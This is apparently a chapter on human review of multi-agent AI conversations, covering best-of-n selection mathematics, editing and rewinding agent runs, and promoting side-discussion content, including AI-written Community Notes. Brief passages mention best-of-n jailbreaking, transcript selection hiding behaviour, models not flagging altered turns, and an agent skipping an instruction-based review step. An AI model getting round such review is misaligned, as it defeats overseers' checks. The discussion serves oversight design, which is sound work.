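A choice among n candidates carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among four candidates therefore carries at most two bits. It carries less if the reviewer nearly always picks the first candidate or if some candidates are identical.

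Over 20 turns with four candidates each, the reviewer contributes at most 40 bits, enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of choices. A reviewer could put in as much information by typing "fuel" and a space, since five characters of plain text take up 40 bits at eight bits each. The limit therefore no longer applies once a human critic in CAMEL uses the menu entry for typing a message. It also doesn't limit the consequences of choosing, since a single choice between a draft that recommends the buses and one that opposes them could decide what the report concludes.

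### How far selection shifts the messages

Another measure compares the selected messages with what the same agent would have written without a gate. The mathematics comes from best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the best. The same mathematics applies when a person ranks the candidates consistently.

Let π(y) be the probability that the agent writes message y, and πₙ(y) the probability that y is the selected message. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the shift from one to the other:

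D = Σ πₙ(y) log(πₙ(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over all possible messages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, D is zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

D ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value. With four candidates, it is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats.

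The theorem has conditions. The candidates must be independent draws from one model with the same context. The reviewer must have a fixed ranking of all possible messages, without ties, and must always take the highest-ranked candidate. The number of possible messages must be finite, which is true of text with a maximum length. (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the result to models with continuous outputs.)

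The proof turns messages into points on a line:

1. Arrange all possible messages from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability. Picking a random point on the line and taking the message whose segment it falls in is then the same as drawing a message from the model.
2. For n candidates, pick n random points. The best candidate belongs to the point farthest to the right. All n points lie to the left of v with probability vⁿ, so the rightmost point has density nvⁿ⁻¹.
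3. A message whose segment runs from a to b had probability b − a before selection. Its probability is now bⁿ − aⁿ.
4. The divergence between the rightmost point and a single random point is the integral of nvⁿ⁻¹ log(nvⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the integral of nvⁿ⁻¹ log v. The second integral is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.
5. The other agents see only the message, and not where in its segment the point fell. Merging points into segments can hide differences between the two distributions but can't create any, so D is at most the value in step 4.

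The bound is nearly exact when every possible message is improbable. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is an upper limit on the probability of any single message. If no message has a probability above one in a million, the gap for four candidates is below 0.00003 nats. For very short answers, the bound can be far too high. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. With four candidates, the shift is 0.46 nats, and it never exceeds 0.69 however many candidates the reviewer gets.

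Real reviewers are often inconsistent, but a looser limit still applies to them. A message can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability without gating. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore never exceeds n, so D is at most log n, or 1.39 nats for four candidates. This limit holds for any way of choosing, even if the candidates aren't independent, as long as each one has the same distribution as an ungated message.

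#### Over a whole conversation

Beirami and colleagues also show that when a model writes a response in blocks and a program selects the best of n candidates for each block, the total shift is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for one block. A conversation has the same structure, with messages as the blocks, so 20 turns with four candidates each give a total shift of at most 20 × 0.636, or about 12.7 nats.

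Another of their results covers a reviewer who keeps drawing outputs until one passes some threshold. If a fraction w of outputs pass, the shift is log(1/w). Producing a shift of 12.7 nats this way would mean running entire conversations without a gate and keeping only one in about 336,000. The reviewer at the gate produces the same shift by reading 80 candidates.

Adding up the turns gives a valid bound only if rejected candidates don't influence later ones. If they stayed in the agent's context, its next candidates would come from a different distribution than an ungated agent's. CAMEL largely avoids this because it keeps rejected candidates out of memory.

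Extra candidates bring diminishing returns. When a reviewer selects one message from n candidates, it beats a new message sent without review at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the reviewer's own ranking, counting ties as half. This limit is 80% with four candidates and about 89% with eight, though the reviewer must read twice as many messages.

### Rare behaviour

The shift in nats is a poor guide to how much more often one particular behaviour will occur. Suppose that each candidate has a 5% chance of containing a request to see the original bus trial, whichever agent writes it and whatever came before. Without a gate, the expected number of requests in 20 messages is one. With four candidates per message, the chance that at least one contains a request is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If the officer always picks a candidate with the request when there is one, the expected number in 20 messages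 rises to about 3.7.

Suppose instead that the officer finds these requests tedious and avoids them whenever possible. Such a request then enters the conversation only if all four candidates contain one, which has a probability of 0.05⁴ at each turn.

| Candidates per turn | Most bits per choice | Largest shift per turn, in nats | Expected requests in 20 turns, if always picked | Expected requests in 20 turns, if always avoided |
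|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 3.7 | 0.000125 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.20 | 6.7 | Below 0.000000001 |

Selection is much better at hiding a behaviour than at producing it. Choosing among four candidates can raise a behaviour's frequency at most fourfold, but here it cuts the frequency by a factor of 8,000. If the officer chooses at random among otherwise equal candidates, hiding the requests also takes a smaller shift (about 0.05 nats per turn) than picking them whenever they appear (0.12).

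Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on the divergence could help risk-management teams guarantee that a system stays close to a safe reference model. That seems right for broad capabilities, but the guarantee is weak for a rare behaviour, because a shift far below the bound can make the behaviour several times more common or remove it almost entirely. They also point out that best-of-n can jailbreak a model (get it to produce what its safety training normally prevents) if the scoring rewards harmful outputs.

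When a reviewer can ask for more candidates, n is not fixed. If the officer keeps redrawing until a request appears, all 20 messages will contain one, and each turn will take an average of 20 draws.

### What a selected transcript can show

Suppose the officer publishes a 20-turn transcript to show that agents check one another's sources, and four of the messages ask for the original trial. A reader who doesn't know about the selection would estimate that the agents ask in 20% of their messages. But if the officer chose each message from four candidates and took a request whenever there was one, the estimated chance that a single candidate asks is 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or about 5.4%.

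If no one edited the transcript, it shows that the agents can write these messages in these contexts. One example of an agent asking for sources is enough to refute a claim that agents never do. Selection may not be enough to explain a surprising message, however. If a message had a one-in-a-million chance per candidate, the chance of finding it among 80 candidates would be about 1 in 12,500, so a sceptic would need a better explanation than the officer's choices.

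This argument works for single messages but not for the direction of a whole conversation. For example, a discussion might turn from bus prices to an attack on the council in four successive steps, each with a 5% chance of appearing in any one candidate. Without a reviewer, agents would take all four steps in a row about once in 160,000 attempts. A reviewer who sees four candidates at each step, and picks the next step whenever it appears, would get there about once in 845. Each message looks like something the agent might plausibly have written, but the reviewer has strongly influenced the path of the conversation.

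A transcript of selected messages is least reliable as evidence of what the agents don't write. If a reviewer who disliked insults chose each of 20 messages from four candidates, the lack of insults in the transcript is only weak evidence that the agents don't produce them. Such a transcript therefore doesn't show that the agents are safe to run without the reviewer.

For a transcript to count as evidence of how agents tend to behave, its publisher has to disclose at least these things:

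- **The number of candidates, n, at every turn.** This includes redraws and any messages the reviewer typed. It should also include complete runs that the publisher discarded, because picking the best of ten conversations is another selection, on top of the choices within each one.
- **The rejected candidates.** With all 80, a reader can count how often the behaviour appeared and needn't estimate it from the 20 that the reviewer liked. In CAMEL, `step` returns only the chosen messages, and CAMEL-AI's sample program prints only those, so the developer has to save the others in a log before the critic chooses.
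- **The criterion.** An AI critic in CAMEL has one in its prompt, by default "improving the task performance". A human critic gets no such prompt, so the program holds no statement of what the person was looking for. The reviewer should write the criterion down before the run, since it is easy to invent a respectable one afterwards.

Readers can also use the rejected candidates to check whether the stated criterion was followed. For example, they can see if the officer claims to have chosen the clearest message each time but passed over several clear ones that criticised the council. From the second turn onwards, however, even a full set of candidates doesn't show what the agents would have written by themselves, because every candidate replies to a conversation that the reviewer had already shaped.

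Ungated runs fill that gap. The publisher can run the same agents on the same task several times with n set to 1, and publish every run alongside the selected one. Four such runs of 20 turns need no more generated messages than the selected run did. The agents must not have been trained on the reviewer's choices since the selected run, because the ungated runs would then reflect the reviewer's preferences too.

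## Editing messages and rewinding a conversation

An officer who misses the researcher's mistake at the gate may still notice it later. Suppose the wrong claim about operating costs enters the thread as message 3, and the officer spots it after message 9. By then the drafter has calculated a saving from it, and the critic has argued about the calculation. The officer can edit message 3 in a few seconds, but the agents have already read the old version and acted on it.

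### What a checkpoint has to save

Each agent also has its own state. If the drafter keeps its own copy of the messages, that copy still contains the old figure after the officer corrects the thread. The researcher has a web page open in its browser, and an agent that writes code has files on a disk. Messages 4 to 9 are also a problem, because several of them rely on the error without quoting it.

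The program therefore has to return the whole group to the moment before message 3. Let sᵢ(t) be the state of agent i at step t. With k agents, a checkpoint is

K(t) = (H(t), s₁(t), …, sₖ(t))

To replace the message m(t) with an edited version m′(t), the program restores K(t), delivers m′(t), and lets the agents write all later messages again. The new history begins with H′(t+1) = H(t) + m′(t). The program must save K(t) before it delivers the original message, because the thread alone doesn't record which page the researcher had open.

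### How AGDebugger rewinds a team

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe AGDebugger, an open-source tool for editing messages and rewinding conversations in agent teams built on AutoGen. They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who debugged their agents by reading a saved text file of 50 to 100 or more messages. To test a change, the developers had to restart the whole run and wait for the agents to reach the point where the problem had occurred.

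AGDebugger holds messages in a queue and delivers them in the order they arrived. The user can let the queue run or deliver one message at a time, which works much like a gate because the user can see the next message while it waits. The user can also pause the run and send a new message to one agent or to all of them.

A rewind takes five steps:

1. Before the program processes a message, it calls a `save_state` method on every agent and stores the results as a checkpoint.
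2. The user edits a past message, or picks one to retry unchanged.
3. The program finds the checkpoint from just before that message, and each agent restores its own state through a `load_state` method.
4. The program forks the conversation into a new session. Both sessions share the messages and checkpoints from before the fork.
5. When the user resumes the run, the message goes back into the queue, and the agents continue from there.

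The old session stays available after an edit. AGDebugger draws each session as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, with a dash where it branched from the previous session, so a user can compare what happened before and after the edit.

Some states are too large or too remote to save in full. The web-browsing agent's checkpoint records the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or anything on the website's server. Under this policy, which Epperson and colleagues call "good enough", the agent returns to roughly where it was and looks at the page again before it continues. That should work for a published table of bus costs, but it would probably fail for a half-completed form or a page whose content has changed since the checkpoint.

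LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out a run as a graph of steps, has a similar feature. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two ways to return to an old checkpoint. A replay runs the later steps again, while a fork changes the saved state before running them. Neither deletes the original history. Any pause for human input after the checkpoint also happens again, so an officer who had approved messages 4 to 9 would have to review their replacements. Repeating the review is inconvenient but right, because the replacements are new texts.

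By default, LangGraph treats a group of steps nested inside a larger graph as a single step. If the researcher and the critic hold a side discussion in such a group, the officer can rewind to before the discussion but not to the middle of it, unless the developer gives the group its own checkpoints.

A restored agent has no memory of the branch the user abandoned, so it may repeat the same mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this problem in a system where the agent itself chooses when to go back. The agent writes a note on what it has learned, such as which hypotheses turned out false, and the program adds the note to the restored context. An officer could do much the same by adding a line to the edited message.

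### Fourteen people try to repair a failed run

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people from Microsoft, all experienced with language models. The agent team consisted of an orchestrator, a web browser agent, a file reader, and two agents that wrote and ran code. The researchers picked two questions that this team consistently got wrong. One was how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season, and the failed run was 71 messages long. The other was about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the failed run was 90 messages long.

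In the first part, six participants had 15 minutes per run to look for the errors in both runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version without resets or the visual overview for the other. With the full tool, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before making an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit and reset messages. But they described the errors equally well with both versions, so resets don't seem to have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

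In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They rated message resets 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, yet only two of them got the right answer. Together they made 24 edits, which the researchers sorted into three kinds:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the study | Equivalent in the bus report |
|---|---|---|---|
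| Add specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks, then report the at bats in the first row | Copy the row heading along with each figure |
| Simplify | 5 | Find the player with the most walks, and leave out the at bats for now | Find the fuel costs, and leave out maintenance for now |
| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics | Use the council's own fuel bills and not the other city's trial |

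These are mostly changes to what one agent tells another to do. The officer wants to correct a fact, which may well be easier, because the drafter only has to use the new figure rather than carry out an unfamiliar instruction.

Some reasonable edits failed because of how the agents worked. For example, the web agent could handle only one task per instruction, so it couldn't follow an edited message that sent it to three websites. The tool also let participants change the agents' standing instructions or models, but none did, apparently because they worried about breaking something they didn't understand.

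Both participants who succeeded had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Later edits may have less effect because the model gives more weight to the messages that came before them. After several rounds of edits, one participant resorted to capital letters, writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". This explanation is plausible, but two successes are too few to establish a rule. An early edit may have more influence, but it also discards more of the work that the agents have done since.

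The study's success rate doesn't show how capable current agents are, since the agent team dates from 2024 and the researchers chose the tasks because that team failed them. A more lasting problem is that participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Models sample their output, so a new run can differ from the old one even if the user changes nothing. If a plain re-run from the same point gave the right answer once in twelve attempts, 24 re-runs would produce two right answers on average even if the edits had no effect. The agents' earlier failures on these tasks suggest that the true rate was lower, but the study didn't measure it.

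A user can check whether an edit made a difference by running the edited and unedited versions three times each. If the edit makes no difference and each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that all three edited runs succeed and all three unedited runs fail is p³(1 − p)³, which is at most 1 in 64. For a 71-message run edited near its start, this check requires generating about 400 messages. That is little work for a developer who only compares final answers, but a lot for a reviewer who has to approve each message.

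### Editing the plan before the agents act on it

If early edits work best, the orchestrator's plan is an obvious place to make them. There is also nothing to restore if no agent has acted on the plan yet. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that shows the plan as an editable graph. Each box is a subtask with an assigned agent, and arrows show which later subtasks use its results. The user can run a single box and inspect its output before running the rest.

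AMBIPOM gives the user several ways to change a plan:

- edit the boxes and arrows by hand
- write a comment, from which the planning model rewrites the whole plan
- select part of the graph and have the model rewrite only that part
- have the model split one box into several, or merge several into one

Thirteen people from an industry research lab each repaired four plans with AMBIPOM and four with a basic version that had only hand edits and whole-plan comments. The plans were for questions that needed several agents, such as the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. Participants found editing easier with AMBIPOM, rating the mental effort of changing the graph at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the basic version. But they reached the right answer in 63.5% of tasks with AMBIPOM and 71.2% with the basic version. That is a difference of about four tasks out of 52, which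 is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, though it does count against the hope that easier editing leads to better plans.

Ten of the thirteen participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running anything, while the other three ran it early to see what broke. He and colleagues also noticed that people checked intermediate results carefully at first but accepted plausible-looking answers as they tired. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, much shorter than a full working day of reviewing agents' work.

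Participants were wary of letting the model rewrite a whole plan. One compared it to "rolling a dice" and feared that it would wreck the parts that already worked. A separate test, without human participants, suggests that this fear was exaggerated. The researchers damaged 200 correct plans in 1,150 ways and gave the model, GPT-4o, a written instruction for each repair. When it rewrote the whole plan, an average of at least 97% of the steps outside the damaged part stayed the same for every type of repair. On the mathematics problems, these repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part.

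The instructions in that test described exactly what to fix. A person has to find the fault first, and recheck the whole plan after a full rewrite. Even so, a reviewer who wants a substantial change should probably describe it and let the planner produce a consistent new version, and hand-edit only details such as a wrong figure or the wrong agent.

### Edits that come with a reason

A correction at the gate normally affects one message, so if the researcher regularly misreads tables, the officer will have to keep making similar corrections. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a review page for agents that otherwise run in a text terminal, with a way to carry corrections over to later runs.

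When the agent reaches a step with consequences, such as sending an email, it submits a proposal and waits. The user can approve the proposal, edit or delete parts of it, or ask for a new version of one paragraph. If the user gives a reason for a change, the program saves the reason in `MEMORY.md`, which the agent reads in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to rewrite a formal email in a lighter style with emoji, and the agent used that style in its next reply without a reminder. In another, the user added conditions to two steps of a plan for training an image classifier, and the agent followed them.

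Zhuang and colleagues present three such walkthroughs and say that these are not a controlled user study. The walkthroughs show that the functions work, but not that people catch more errors with them or that the saved reasons improve later output. They also involve one agent at a time.

Saved reasons could cause trouble in a team. "The 40% is for fuel only" is correct for one trial but wrong for the next, so the officer would do better to save a general rule, such as "copy the row heading with every figure". An agent that reads a bad rule in the memory file will also follow it in later runs, when no one remembers writing it. AgentClick lets users inspect proposed memory entries before the program saves them.

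AgentClick has another weakness as a gate. It connects to the agent through written instructions that tell the agent when to submit its work for review. This makes it easy to add to existing agents, but an agent that ignores the instructions could apparently skip the review. A handler in the program that delivers the messages works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

### Words that the agent never wrote

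When the officer changes "operating costs" to "fuel costs" in message 3, the message still carries the researcher's name. Epperson and colleagues point out that AGDebugger delivers edited text as a normal agent message. In LangGraph, a fork records one of the graph's steps as the source of the new values, and the developer can choose which step. Unless the developer adds a label, the drafter can't tell that a person changed the text. It may treat the officer's opinion as a finding from the agent that read the trial, so the missing label can affect the drafter's reasoning as well as obscure who is responsible for the text.

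The researcher agent reads the edited message as its own earlier turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects whether a model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

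If this holds for newer models in longer conversations, the agent could be more likely to stand by an edit in its own voice than by a correction that the officer posts separately. This is useful when the officer is right, but if the officer misreads the trial, the agent would tend to defend the mistake. A separate correction may also work well enough, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them.

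Models usually don't mention such changes. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models asked only to continue a conversation almost never flag a replaced turn of their own, though some can tell when asked directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. When researchers inserted an unlikely word into a model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it, the model typically said it had not.

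In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used a program to replace every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", while the model was still writing. Across 19 open-weight models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. More often the answer became incoherent, and sometimes the model treated the substitution as its own mistake. One model found "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week, explained what it had meant to say, and added "My mistake!"

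The swaps still made the words that followed less predictable to all 19 models than the words in an undisturbed answer. Working with ordinary text, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models trained as assistants continue their own writing with more confidence than similar writing by another model. An officer's sentence may therefore change how the researcher continues, even if the researcher never remarks on it.

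None of these experiments tested a careful human correction in a conversation between agents. Such a correction would be far less jarring than "scarf", and a one-word fix to a figure probably carries little risk. For a longer rewrite, the officer could send the message back and ask the researcher to correct it, so that the researcher's words remain its own. The developer can also add a short note to the edited message that a reviewer changed it. The other agents can then identify the source of the wording, though they may defer to it more because it came from a person.

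### What a rewind leaves behind

Suppose the researcher emailed the neighbouring city's transport office at message 5 to ask about maintenance, and the officer then rewinds the conversation to message 3. The agents no longer have a record of the email, but the transport office still has it. When the office replies, the researcher will have no record of the question, and it may email the office again before the reply arrives.

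Epperson and colleagues use the same example of an email, which nobody can un-send. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) describes a version specific to language models. After a restore, an ordinary program repeats the same request, which the receiving system can recognise as a duplicate, but an agent words its request differently, so the system may not recognise it.

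Even on the user's own computer, a rewind may be incomplete. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the user can restore the conversation, the files, or both. But according to Anthropic, a rewind doesn't restore files that the agent changed through shell commands, or most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). When work is divided among subagents, the user could return to an earlier point in the conversation but still have later versions of the files.

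*Planarian* (2026) takes broader snapshots, which include local files, running processes and the affected data on remote services, even when a service has no checkpoint function of its own. A rollback can reverse an agent's update to a remote database, but presumably not the effects of an email that someone has already read.

The server that runs the model stores intermediate results from text it has already processed, so traces of an abandoned branch can also remain there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that results left over from an abandoned branch changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the branch's text. An officer who reads the corrected thread cannot see this. The paper therefore includes the server, the session history and any unfinished writes to memory in a complete rollback, along with the context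 itself.

For outside actions, the same paper points to the simpler measure of holding them in a buffer and checking them before they take effect. The program could hold the researcher's emails until the end of a stage, when the officer is less likely to want to rewind past them. The transport office would then get one email with the right question, though the researcher would wait longer for the answer.

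## Promoting material from side discussions into the shared record

Rewinding a conversation takes a lot of work because agents have already built on the text that the reviewer wants to remove. A team can avoid some of that work by keeping side discussions, where agents talk and draft freely, separate from the shared record that everyone relies on. A person promotes material by moving it from a side discussion into the shared record.

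Let S(t) be the side record and c(t) the material agents add to it at step t. Agents don't need approval to add material, so S(t+1) = S(t) + c(t). The shared record H(t) grows only when the reviewer selects something from S(t). Unlike at an ordinary gate, the discussion continues while the reviewer decides, and anything the reviewer doesn't select stays in the side record. If the reviewer is away, the side record can keep growing while the shared record stays the same.

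The drawback is that agents in the side discussion read one another's messages before anyone checks them. If the researcher posts the wrong claim about operating costs, the drafter and the critic may adopt it, and the officer then finds three agents agreeing on a misreading.

### DocuTeam: discussions beside a document

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *DocuTeam*, describe a system of this kind built on Notion, a commercial document editor. The agents' discussions hang beside the parts of the document they concern, and the user moves useful content into the text. It works like this:

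1. In a side panel, the user gives each agent a name, a picture and a short description, such as a budget-conscious manager.
2. The user drags one or more agents onto a block of the document, such as a paragraph, and picks a mode: Idea for new options, Discussion for trade-offs, or Evaluation for criticism of the draft.
3. A moderator agent in the background chooses the next speaker, asks the user a question, or ends the discussion when it has met its goal.
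4. A bubble beside the block shows who is taking part and a one-line summary. The user can open the thread, write in it, and add or remove agents.
5. The user drags a message, or a line from the thread's summary, into the document, and the system rewrites it to fit the surrounding text.

Agents can also start discussions. When the user pauses for two seconds after an edit, the system selects at least three agents, and each agent rates how much the edited block needs each mode on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average rating for any mode is above 0.75, a discussion begins.

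Two details weaken the user's control. In step 5, a model rewrites the message the user chose before it enters the document, so the user has to read it again there. The agents also update their long-term memories after every turn, including with points they have agreed on. As with the memory stores described earlier, a claim can therefore carry over into the next discussion even though the user never promoted it.

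#### What the study found

Before building the system, Lee and colleagues held a design workshop with 15 frequent users of AI tools. People in three of the five groups wanted to pick ideas out of a discussion and apply them to their work, and all five groups asked for summaries so that they could skip the full conversation. But in the later study, all but two participants barely read the summaries. They wanted to follow the argument itself. Reading the argument is probably the better habit for anyone deciding what to promote, because summaries can leave things out.

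That study had 20 participants, who each improved two half-written event plans, one for an academic workshop and one for a sports day. They used DocuTeam for one plan and a simpler version for the other, with 30 minutes for each. The simpler version had the same discussion engine and automatic summaries, but users had to start each discussion themselves from a separate panel, and every discussion was about the whole document. Two experienced event planners then rated the 40 plans without knowing which version had been used for each.

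| Measure | DocuTeam | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Relevance (out of 5) | 3.30 | 2.78 |
| Specificity (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.28 |
| Workability (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Messages applied to the document | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| Words added or changed | 449 | 323 |
| Messages sent to steer the agents | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The difference in workability could easily be chance. The differences in novelty and relevance are barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.048), and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing four ratings. The evidence for a gain in specificity is much stronger, but participants also wrote more with DocuTeam, and longer plans tend to contain more detail. Participants were no more confident in their DocuTeam plans than in the others, and some said the agents' counterarguments had left them less sure.

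The study shows that people use more of a discussion when it appears beside the relevant text and they can drag messages into the document. Participants in both versions chose what went into the document, so the study doesn't compare promotion with letting agents write there directly. Nobody checked whether the promoted messages were true. That may not matter much for an event plan, but the bus report depends on a figure, and an officer who can easily drag in twelve messages may check each one less carefully.

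### Community Notes: a crowd at the gate

The largest body of evidence on promotion comes from X (formerly Twitter). In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts. A new note is visible only to other contributors, who rate it. If it passes, X shows it to everyone under the post. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI accounts that propose notes, but only people rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, arguing that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, regardless of who drafted them.

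The programme shows what happens to a large number of AI-written drafts when nothing reaches the public record without human approval. But a crowd controls that record, which is quite different from one person controlling a team of agents. The raters don't decide what an agent reads next, and the AI accounts aren't working on a joint task.

#### A rule for people who disagree

An early version of the programme recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group with one political view could push a note through under that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the present approach, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

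r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's own score, i_n, captures what these terms leave unexplained, and X shows the note if this score is high enough. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings alone.

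In a small invented example, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. (X now also has "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.) μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1.

| | Helpful ratings from −1 | Helpful ratings from +1 | Share helpful | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 0.2 |

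For note A, the formula has to give 1 for the first group and 0 for the second:

0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0 and f_n = −0.5. Viewpoint accounts for all of note A's support, so its score is 0. For note B, the right-hand sides are 0.8 and 0.6, which gives i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.1. The 84% rule would have recommended note A but not note B, whereas the new rule ranks B higher.

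The real program estimates all these quantities together. It also applies a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero, which only more ratings can overcome. With an illustrative penalty strength of 5, if note B keeps the same pattern of support, its score after n ratings is 0.2n/(n + 5), or 0.13 after ten ratings and 0.19 after a hundred. A good note can therefore stay out of the record because too few people have rated it.

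Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes selected in this way were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. But the rule measures agreement rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that a model tuned for high scores could learn to write notes that persuade both sides but are wrong.

#### How AI notes fared with the raters

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 users.

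X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The comparison is unfair to the AI notes, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

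The advantage looks smaller when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. So the AI writer was about as good as the volunteers, and perhaps slightly better, at writing notes that raters liked.

The AI writer's clearest weakness was judging whether a post needed a note at all, which matters because even an accurate note may not belong in the record. Raters who had complaints about an AI note chose the tag "not needed" 36.6% of the time, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The figure for human notes was 25.7%.

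Raters also catch plain errors. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that called President Trump a private citizen or said that an incident in September 2025 happened after his presidency ended. Raters kept both kinds of note out of the shared record.

#### Rejected, or never decided

When X doesn't show a Community Note, raters may have rejected it or may never have reached a decision. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, separates these outcomes for 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

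| Notes | Shown | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: AI | 18.0% | 2.3% | 79.7% |
| R Street Institute: human | 8.9% | 4.1% | 86.9% |
| Li and Bakker: AI | 13.1% | 1.1% | 85.8% |
| Li and Bakker: human | 18.0% | 4.1% | 77.9% |

AI notes did better than human notes in the first study and worse in the second, probably because the studies used such different sets of human notes. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that their AI writer had also covered, all of which users had flagged. The R Street Institute counted every human note, including many warnings about crypto scams and many notes saying that a post was not misleading.

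Rejection is rare in all four rows. Among decided notes, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones succeeded. R Street Institute uses this success rate as its measure of quality and estimates that about 6,200 more AI notes would have been shown if 7,040 neglected ones had received enough ratings. That estimate is probably too high. Raters choose what to rate and can skip notes they don't find useful, so the neglected notes may well be worse than the decided ones.

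The "neither" column also includes notes that many people rated. If a note's support comes mostly from one side, a filter holds it back, and its official status remains "needs more ratings". By R Street Institute's count, only 7,040 of roughly 22,500 AI notes with that status were short of ratings, so the filter held back the rest, about two thirds. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports a different split for June 2026, when 54% of undecided notes by all writers had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to be shown.

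Software removes some notes before human raters can reject them. Miller and colleagues built X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, which checks the ratings on its notes every minute. Once a note has at least three ratings, the system deletes it if a model predicts that it will fail. Automatic filters also remove most drafts before any rater sees them. In four weeks, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the largest of its source lists and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. X showed notes on 946. Human raters decided which notes reached the public, but they chose from about an eighth of what the models had drafted.

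When an officer promotes messages from a side discussion, the team's log should show which of the remaining messages the officer read and refused, and which the officer never opened. If the officer promotes 12 messages out of 100, the officer may never have opened many of the other 88. An agent or colleague who later finds one of those 88 needs to know whether the officer refused it or never read it.

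#### Revising a draft with the crowd's help

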